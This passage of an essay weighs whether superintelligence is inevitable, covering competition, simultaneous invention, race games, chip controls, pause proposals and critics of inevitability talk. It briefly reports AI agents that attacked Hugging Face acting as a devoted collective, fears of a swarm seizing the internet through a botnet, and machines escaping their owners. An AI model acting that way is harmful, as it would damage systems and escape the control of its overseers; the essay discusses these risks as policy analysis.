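In Dafoe's own explanation, each group can adopt or ignore a new technology. When one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must copy that group or lose resources to it, so eventually most of the surviving societies are ones that adopted the technology. Dafoe says technology "merely opens the door" and competition "forces us through." This can happen even if nobody wants the result. It can also happen without anyone losing a war, because leaders imagine the defeat and act beforehand, much as aircraft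 designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing one airplane after another. Dafoe's main historical case is Japan, which gave up firearms for about two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853.

Statistical evidence supports part of this argument. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that, over two hundred years, states adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Most of these technologies came from abroad, so the finding concerns adoption and doesn't show that rivalry produces inventions. It also implies that competitive pressure varies. Dafoe himself says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

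His mechanism also requires the adopter to benefit. In his thesis, he placed the natural environment above military and economic competition because a society can defeat its neighbors and still collapse if it exhausts its land. The same reasoning applies to a machine that escapes its owner. The society that built it would gain no competitive advantage, although its neighbors might not survive to learn from the mistake.

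### The order of discovery

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the boldest recent statement of the whole argument. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. They write that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order," whatever people now choose. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop, and reject the common picture of humanity as the captain of a ship. The essay is about automating all human work and does not use the word "singularity," but its conclusion would also apply to a singularity, because machines that could do every job could do AI research.

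They begin by arguing that inventions depend on earlier ones. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could invent the telescope, and to generate electricity before they could invent electric lighting. Nobody designed this "tech tree," a term from strategy games in which each discovery unlocks others. When the prerequisites are in place, they say, "invention follows quickly." They estimate from sales by the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Dafoe describes a similar window for AI in general. Researchers had some of the key ideas decades before computing was cheap enough to use them, and once it is very cheap, any doctoral student can stumble on the missing ones.

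A contributor to Asterisk magazine has drawn a technology tree with more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections, from stone tools to robotaxis. The tree shows what an invention needs, but an invention can have everything it needs and still not appear. Glassblowing is about two thousand years old and water clocks are older, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, when people already had mechanical clocks. The tree's maker doubts that anyone could use it to work out the next big technology.

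The telescope is also an awkward example for Barnett and colleagues. Italians were wearing spectacles by about 1290, but the first telescopes date from 1608. A defender could reply that medieval lenses were too poor, so the real prerequisite was a good lens. That may be right, but if people can redefine the prerequisites once they know the date of an invention, they can always conclude that the invention followed quickly.

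### What simultaneous invention shows

Barnett and colleagues rely most on inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminum by dissolving aluminum oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's papers fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, about a month apart.

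Sociologists have collected such cases for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in 1922, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010) quotes their question about six men who each claimed to have put an electric motor on a train: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The American sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, so a discovery made only once needs explaining. Merton (1963) also remarked that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly pointed out the pattern over a century and a half, so the idea of multiple discovery was itself discovered more than once.

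A list of simultaneous discoveries does not show how common they are, though. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed attempts to measure this and found independent discovery fairly common for ideas that people know will be big and much less common for others. He tentatively estimates, as quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), that 2 to 3 percent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that a given invention has perhaps an 8 percent chance of being reinvented within a decade. If that rate held steady, an invention would have a 50 percent chance of being reinvented within about 83 years.

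Merton explained low numbers like these by arguing that people stop looking for a discovery once it is public, so many single discoveries would have been multiples if nobody had published first. His evidence, according to the historian of science John Hedley Brooke, was that scientists hurry to publish, which makes sense only if they expect to be beaten. The argument is reasonable, and it means Clancy's figures probably understate how replaceable inventors are. But if both multiples and single discoveries count as support for the theory, only a long delay can count against it. The hourglass is such a case, since for over a thousand years nobody had invented it and so nobody could have forestalled anyone else. Superintelligence, however, is certainly an idea that people know will be big, so we can learn little about it from the average rate for inventions.

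Suppose that Merton was entirely right. A discovery with many independent discoverers is one that no single person could have prevented by staying at home. That is different from saying that it would have come whatever everybody did. If ten teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of making a discovery in the next ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

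If one of the ten teams quits, the chance falls only from 89 to 87 percent. If five quit, it falls to 67 percent, and if all ten quit, it is zero. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that losing one team makes little difference, but not evidence about whether ten teams would be trying in the first place.

Hall and Héroult had read much the same chemistry, both needed the cheap current that improved dynamos had recently made available, and both could expect to get rich. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have been working on the problem, but a change in the conditions they shared would have affected both. AI companies likewise release similar models within months of one another, and they draw on the same published research, the same few chipmakers and the same investors. One company that abstains alone will therefore change little. Counting multiple discoveries cannot show whether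 governments could change the conditions the companies share.

### Civilizations that never met

Barnett and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that avoids some of these problems. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than ten thousand years, so they had no dynamos or journals in common. Yet both had irrigation, street grids around central plazas, dyed cotton, money, monumental stone buildings, a monarch, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to vertebrates and octopuses, which separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

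In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies by pointing out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never on a cart. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull one. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Maya had built raised, paved roads suitable for them, including one that ran nearly straight for over sixty miles. The Incas had llamas but used them to carry cargo on their backs. He adds that the Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC that nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for almost two millennia.

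The toy wheels support Barnett and colleagues' claim that a separate civilization will hit on the same idea, but they also show that it may then do nothing with the idea for centuries. Dafoe's mechanism can account for the difference, since the Spanish brought carts to Mexico. The comparison cannot support a timetable, because after ten thousand years apart, one civilization had oceangoing ships, steel and gunpowder and the other had none of them. Convergence this loose is consistent with the claim that a technology will arrive eventually, but it also leaves room for people to delay it for longer than any government has lasted.

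Drago objects that someone who keeps widening the window in this way can never be wrong. The objection holds for the claim that invention follows "eventually," which is why that claim is so mild. But anyone can check the stronger claim that invention follows quickly, and it is sometimes false.

### Technologies without substitutes

Barnett and colleagues respond to the objection that societies have refused some technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that refusal is easy when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. A country without nuclear power, for example, can burn gas. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning is an exception but give it little weight, because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive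 advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it.

Drago objects that they began by saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously when conditions allow, but ended by saying so only of the decisive ones. He also calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because whenever people refuse a technology, the claim's defenders can decide afterward that it was never decisive.

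The charge of narrowing is fair, but the charge of unfalsifiability is too strong, because one can estimate the price of a substitute, or the years before an advantage produces benefits, without knowing whether people adopted the technology. Barnett and colleagues could therefore make their rule testable by naming the decisive technologies in advance. They do this for AI, but they already knew the outcomes of all their historical examples. Their treatment of cloning also concedes more than they seem to notice. A generation of restraint may be little evidence that restraint can last forever, but it would give researchers a very long time to learn how to control superintelligence before anyone builds it.

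Drago's more interesting point is that people can create substitutes. For a long time nothing competed with fossil fuels on price. Governments subsidized solar and wind power before they were commercially viable, manufacturers learned to build them more cheaply, and now they compete. So whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what people funded earlier. Drago wants similar support for AI that assists people, including powerful tools for narrow tasks and models that act for one user. His company builds the latter, so he has a commercial interest in his answer, as Mechanize does in its own.

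Barnett and colleagues think that AI that assists people will always lose to AI that replaces them. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. If they are right, solar power is a poor guide. A solar panel delivers the same electricity as a coal plant, so it needed a subsidy only until it became cheap. AI that waits for a person would remain slower than AI that doesn't, so somebody would have to keep subsidizing it or forbid the alternative. Drago replies that tools that keep people in work would have many more customers than tools that replace them, and could therefore improve faster. He admits that he can't guarantee this.

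Dafoe has a different reason for doubting that anyone can steer technology by changing the order of inventions. A person would have to find two workable paths, when finding even one that others have missed is enough to start a good business. They would then have to foresee where each path leads, and historians of technology have found that people are bad at this. He still thinks it is worth trying, and notes that the whole field of AI safety is an attempt to do it, like inventing the seat belt before the car.

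### Whether coordination can grow

Barnett and colleagues base their argument on the premise that humanity's inability to act together is constant. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, replied that it changes. Humanity is not very coordinated now, but he sees a trend toward acting more deliberately, and he argues that a civilization that could form intentions could choose its path through the tech tree. He describes the present as a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build machines that leave humans without power.

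Kulveit gave no measurements of this trend, and a skeptic could point to treaties that have lapsed. But the Mechanize essay contains some evidence for his view. It lists tax-collecting bureaucracies among the things that the Aztecs and the Spanish both developed. Taxation makes people contribute to something that each would rather leave to the others. If separate civilizations reliably invent institutions that overcome private incentives, then a kingdom can avoid what the essay calls "unavoidable economic incentives."

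It is less clear that the process extends to the whole world. According to Dafoe, states became well organized partly because badly organized ones lost to them. Humanity has no rival to lose to, so competition will not produce worldwide coordination in the same way. People would have to create it for some other reason, such as a shared fear.

### A race between two developers

A simple game shows what such a fear could change. Two developers must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to build a superintelligence or hold back. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

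| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If the other developer holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it illustrates Vinge's argument about bans. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each developer does better by breaking it.

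Now suppose that whoever races alone may lose control of the result. If a controlled victory is worth 4, a runaway machine is worth nothing and the two are equally likely, racing alone is worth 2 on average. Holding back is now the best response to a developer who holds back, since 3 is more than 2. Racing is still the best response to one who races, since 1 is more than 0. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome turns on trust. Let p be the probability that the other developer holds back. Holding back pays 3p on average, and racing pays 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when

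3p > 1 + p, that is, when p > 1/2

A developer should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Rousseau described hunters in this position, who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare. The dilemma becomes a stag hunt when racing alone is worth less than 3. With these numbers, that happens when the winner has more than a one in four chance of losing control.

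Trust gets harder as the number of developers grows. If one developer racing is enough to undermine the others' restraint, a developer facing ten others must think it more likely than not that all ten will hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 93 percent likely to do so.

Agreements can change the payoffs too. If an inspector could reliably impose a penalty greater than 1 on anyone who races, holding back would be better whatever the other developer did, even in the original table. Developers who meet repeatedly can also punish each other without an inspector, because if one races this year, the other will race next year. With the original payoffs, that threat can sustain restraint as long as each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. The threat does nothing if the first victory ends the competition, as an intelligence explosion might, but it could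 work for the smaller advances on which Vinge's argument depends, if each developer can see what the other is doing.

Barnett and colleagues would reject both versions of the game, because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and vast wealth, which would make a joint race worth more than joint restraint. People who disagree about the danger can also end up in the same race. Suppose one developer is sure of keeping control and values racing alone at 4, while a more cautious developer values it at 2. The confident developer races whatever the cautious one does. Knowing this, the cautious developer can hold back and get 0 or race and get 1, so it races too, even though it thinks the winner may lose control.

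## The case that people can still prevent or steer it

A developer who races only because a rival is racing would stop if the rival did. Many people who think a singularity is possible, and even near, therefore see it as something people are still deciding. Some want to prevent it, at least until strict conditions are met. Others want to delay it so that safety research and governments can catch up. A third group expects it to happen roughly when predicted and wants to steer it by building protective technologies before dangerous ones.

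### Joy's relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. A conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed him. He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes rare materials and a government's budget, but the new technologies might take only knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up certain lines of research altogether. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and an oath for scientists to refuse dangerous work.

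Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* by asking whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had dropped their treatments because somebody might misuse the same technology. He also argued that only a totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban, and that such a ban would leave the research to the people least likely to be careful. But he accepted narrow bans, such as one on nanomachines that can reproduce in the open environment. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that no state could check that another had given up AI, because AI is easy to hide and has both peaceful and military uses.

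The question about cancer is a good objection to Joy, who wanted to restrict whole fields. It is a weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence alone, because narrower AI can also look for drugs. On enforcement, Joy and his critics all assumed that builders would need little besides knowledge. That has been wrong for AI so far, because companies train the most capable systems on tens of thousands of specialized chips. In this respect, AI is more like the atomic bomb than Joy expected.

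### Chips as a lever

One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three firms make nearly all the fast memory they need. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that a government can count, trace and withhold chips, which it can't do with an algorithm once somebody has copied it. Large data centers are also hard to hide. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their cooling and other equipment, draw roughly 150 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the substations and cooling systems.

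Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose controlling chips in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, so they want a treaty that halts development everywhere. States would move advanced chips into data centers that inspectors monitor. They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient AI methods, and they accept that states might have to bomb a data center that violated the treaty.

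The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has far broader support. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement is only a few lines long and includes nothing about who would enforce the prohibition, which probably made it easier for people with little else in common to sign.

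Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty a month later that fills in such details. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took, and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s. These two numbers fit together. An H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so sixteen of them would take

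10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the limit. Inspectors could therefore ignore anyone with a smaller cluster, at least at first.

A fixed limit on computing becomes less safe over time because researchers keep learning to do more with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a limit set a thousand times below the danger point would be safe for ten halvings, or a little under seven years. A halt would slow this progress, because researchers test their ideas on large clusters, but would not end it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. That part of their plan is relinquishment in Joy's sense, and it is harder to verify because inspectors can't count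 ideas as they can chips.

A halt would also require both the United States and China to want one. Together they could probably pressure most other countries to join by withholding chips, but nobody could pressure either of them that way. Both governments would have to believe that a superintelligence would be a disaster even for its owner, and neither has acted as if it believes this.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a halt to solve the problem by itself. They suggest using the time to make people more intelligent, so that someone might eventually learn to build a superintelligence safely. Vinge counted biologically enhanced people among his routes to a singularity, so by his definition Yudkowsky and Soares would be exchanging one kind of singularity for another that they trust more.

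### Grace and the employees' letter

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote "Let's think about slowing down AI" in December 2022, when even people who feared AI mostly considered slowing it hopeless. She argued that they had given up too early, seeing only a choice between doing nothing and setting up a world government, and overlooking ordinary measures such as regulation, persuading researchers, or refusing to fund certain projects. She also doubted that AI was a typical arms race, since a country gains nothing by winning if the AI it builds kills its own people.

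By July 2026 many of the people building AI systems agreed that the world might need to slow AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warned that automated research could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for it, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

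John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly to help create common knowledge, so that everyone knows everyone else sees the need. This matters if the race is a stag hunt, where the outcome depends on whether the players trust each other to cooperate. But the signatories are employees, and most do not decide what their companies do.

### Amodei's plan

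Amodei, who does run a company, also signed. In September he published an essay with nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective," and he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

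Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show researchers what could go wrong. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed first letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, then having democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

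Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is his clearest statement that the outcome is open. He says the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he had called the coming rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable." The two statements are compatible because he treats the technology's arrival as settled, but not its speed or form. He still thinks that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable." Anthropic went further on one point in June, writing in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, "is not inevitable."

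The November essay outlines a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five parts.

| Part | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and internal training |
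| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help to improve the next one |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

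Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop, finds a wait of 14 days per generation of models absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that nobody will be able to stop AI after six more generations. The waits would then add up to 84 days.

That arithmetic is fair if each generation takes months, but a fixed wait matters more as the process speeds up. A 14-day wait lengthens a 180-day generation by 8 percent, but doubles the length of one that machines have cut to 14 days. However fast the machines work, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year in which a new model improves its successor, and a 90-day wait allows four. That limit would rule out hyperbolic growth, though a few very large steps could be just as dangerous as many small ones. So far, the wait binds only Anthropic.

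A speed limit is also harder to verify than a halt. From outside, a data center where a model is designing its successor looks much like one where it is answering customers. A data center that has shut down is easier to identify because it uses almost no power. This is why Amodei's plan depends on people inside the companies. It would be much harder to place such people in Chinese laboratories, or Chinese inspectors in American ones.

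### Objections from Sacks, Karpf and Goertzel

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks that companies worried about their own products should simply slow down. He told them to ask for nothing in return and said that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should keep AI in check (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also considers the fears exaggerated and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

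Sacks is right that nobody needs a law to stop. Anthropic answers, in a passage Downes (2026) quotes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. The companies also need the government's permission for some of what they propose, because competitors who agree to limit their work may be breaking antitrust law. Liability can't deter a company from risking extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, or damage much larger than the company's own worth. If a firm worth a trillion dollars risks a hundred trillion dollars of damage, it can lose at most a hundredth of what it might destroy.

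But Anthropic's recent behavior gives Sacks some support. It delayed a model by at least six weeks without any law requiring it to, and its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish every delay.

Dave Karpf, who writes about the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the danger worse and holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects that the industry may end up policing itself under a plan from the company that is currently winning. The November outline partly meets this objection, since it would let the government or licensed testers block a company's training runs. It is unclear whether Congress will pass anything like it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress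 to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests that their prospects may improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. For now there is a White House accord from September, in which six companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

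Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence," thinks Amodei's worry is sincere but mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), he argues that any person, company or country competing for limited resources can become grandiose and self-protective. He therefore rejects the idea that the world is safe once the right people control AI.

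If Goertzel is right about people, outside inspection matters more, and Amodei's plan includes it. The mixed motives are a bigger problem abroad. Amodei promises that companies could slow down together without giving up the American lead, and he wants to keep restricting the chips China can buy. Goertzel reports that Beijing denounced the September essay as a "Cold War playbook." China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it in second place, so Amodei may have to choose between preserving the lead and getting the agreement.

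### Whether one company should stop

Häggström and others want the companies to stop without waiting for anyone. Supporters call this strategy SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November 2026. He supports a global pause, but in case nobody agrees to one, he wants to keep open a "plan C," in which safety-minded companies build up a lead over their rivals. They would pause just before AI became seriously dangerous and work on making one system safe until their rivals had almost caught up.

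Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports part of this. If researchers learn most from the models closest to the dangerous ones, they would learn more in a month just before the dangerous models arrive than in a month now. But they would have to recognize that point when they reached it, and Häggström compares the situation to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon. They would also need a lead over their competitors. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American companies are usually only a few months apart and that China is seldom more than a year behind them. CA23 (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic would probably have less than a month to use this way.

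Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), arguing that plan C is the same as racing until the pause comes. He would judge a plan by what happens if everyone adopts it. If every company believes it is the careful one and acts on that belief, they all speed up.

A proposal by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving avoids much of this dispute. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he suggests that one leading company publicly stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. If its rivals were racing only out of fear, they now have less to fear and may stop too. If they carry on, the company has lost some weeks but learned more about why they are racing. Irving also questions the common claim that a company would more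 readily promise to pause if others do than pause outright, because such a promise commits it to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

### When a delay changes the outcome

Suppose that dangerous AI is C years away, that learning to control it will take S years, and that people can delay the AI by d years. The delay prevents a disaster only if

C < S ≤ C + d

If S is less than C, the researchers would have finished in time anyway. If S is more than C + d, the disaster still happens, d years later. Someone who thinks S is equally likely to be any length up to 20 years should expect an 84-day delay to prevent the disaster about 1 percent of the time, and a two-year delay about 10 percent of the time. One percentage point is a lot if everyone's life depends on it, but how small it is helps explain why Häggström is unimpressed.

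The formula leaves out some things that could matter more than the length of the delay. Moving 100 engineers from capabilities to safety shortens S as well as lengthening C. But if AI systems will do much of the safety research, delaying them also delays their help. A pause in training alone could let chips and ideas pile up, so that progress would jump when training resumed, erasing much of the gain. Slower rivals might also catch up during a pause, leaving more developers to coordinate later.

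Delay can also do harm. About 60 million people die every year, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a needless delay would let many people die who could have been saved. Kurzweil made the same argument in his reply to Joy, and it is strongest against delays too short to make AI safer. But even a delay that changes only the date gives everyone the extra time, and Häggström says he would normally be grateful for three more months of life.

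### Building the protection first

People who want to steer a singularity try to influence which technologies exist when it arrives. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Writers now usually call this differential technology development. Buterin has promoted a version of it since 2023 under the name "d/acc," in which the d stands mainly for defense. Examples include producing vaccines quickly enough to stop an engineered virus and repairing software before attackers have AI that can find the flaws. Anthropic made such repairs on a small scale during its delay, finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, often with the help of its own models.

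This approach requires much less cooperation from rivals than a halt or a speed limit does, and one laboratory can start on its own. A vaccine, for example, works whether or not China has signed an agreement, and no inspector has to check that others are making vaccines too.

This works only if defense can win. Someone defending a company's network has to close every serious hole, because an attacker needs only one. The protection also has to arrive well before the attacks, and fast progress shortens that lead. If rivals are six months behind, defenders have six months to repair what the newest models can break, but hospitals and water companies often take longer than that to update their software.

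Choosing what to speed up is harder than it sounds, as Dafoe warned. In 2017 a group that included safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, hoping to make machines do what people want, showed how to train a system on people's judgments of its behavior. The method later made language models much better at following instructions, which helped turn ChatGPT into a product that hundreds of millions of people use. ChatGPT's success drew far more money and more competitors into AI development. The researchers' work improved control over the models of the time, but it also left less time to learn how to control the next ones.

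## The case that talk of inevitability hides human decisions

People who want to steer a singularity assume that somebody is making decisions. Another group of critics, mostly scholars and writers, argue that talk of inevitability makes those decisions hard to see. In their view, engineers, executives and investors choose what to build and then describe the result as something happening to everyone, themselves included. A person can accept this criticism and still expect superintelligence, though many of the critics don't expect it.

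Critics make four claims about people who call a singularity inevitable, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that these people describe technology as the actor and leave out the humans involved. The second is that they draw attention away from the harm AI does now and toward a future event. The third is that they hand authority to the few who claim to understand the technology. The fourth is that they blame progress for layoffs, surveillance and accidents that particular people caused or could have prevented.

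### Weizenbaum and the program without an author

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, released ELIZA in 1966. The program imitated a psychotherapist, often by rephrasing what the user typed as a question. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, he thought of ELIZA as a gimmick. He was disturbed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

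*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), an article in *Science*, criticizes people for letting technology determine which questions they ask. For example, someone worried about huge data banks might ask whether anybody needs them, but experts ask only how to make them safe, which assumes that people will have them. Weizenbaum writes that "technology is our dream" and that people have to decide how it ends.

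One of Weizenbaum's examples was the software that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers spent years writing such systems, and most of them had moved on by the time anyone used the software, so nobody fully understood it. Officials believed that they were still making policy, but no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says." When Weizenbaum's father ended arguments by saying "it is written," Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree, which a critic cannot do with a program that nobody understands.

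Weizenbaum then turned to colleagues who called bigger computer systems, networks and speech recognition inevitable. He wrote that anyone who says this must believe either that society has already lost control of its technology or that "if I don't do it, someone else will." He called the second position thoroughly immoral but gave no argument for this. He wanted scientists to learn to say no, and in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described the myth of inevitability as a tranquilizer for the conscience because it relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility.

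He had less to say against the first position. He called it a self-fulfilling dream, but his own account of large systems lends it some support. Once people depend on a system they don't understand, he argued, they can neither change it safely nor do without it. His view is consistent if people make the real choice before they come to depend on the system. But then a scientist who says it is too late may one day be right.

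Rejecting a technology also has drawbacks that are easy to miss in advance. Weizenbaum suspected that speech recognition would be used mainly to spy on private conversations. Intelligence agencies do use it, but so do deaf people who read captions and people who can't type. His argument holds despite this mistake, because he claimed only that somebody has to weigh such consequences, and a person who calls the technology inevitable has stopped weighing them.

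### Machines that somebody preferred

*The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's remark that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" existing pressures. He did not think they had driven history. Other scholars have looked for the decisions behind older machines.

In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" the American political theorist Langdon Winner retold the story of Cyrus McCormick II. In the mid-1880s McCormick put about $500,000 worth of new molding machines into his family's reaper factory in Chicago. He wanted to get rid of the skilled molders who had organized a union, though a visitor would have taken the machines for progress. Unskilled workers used them to make worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick stopped using the machines after three years, when the skilled molders were gone.

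The historian David Noble studied automatic machine tools in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate a lathe or a milling machine. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements so it could repeat them. In numerical control, programmers in an office wrote the instructions as numbers. The US Air Force paid MIT to develop numerical control, and manufacturers largely dropped record-playback. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took control of the work away from machinists.

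It also had a technical advantage. Programmers could specify the complicated curved parts that new aircraft needed, which a machinist could hardly cut by hand. So the managers' wish for power was not the only reason. But both designs worked for many ordinary parts, and the people who paid had their own reasons for choosing one. This is a problem for the view of Barnett and colleagues that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They could reply that competition removes bad choices in the end. McCormick's machines did disappear, but the union did not come back.

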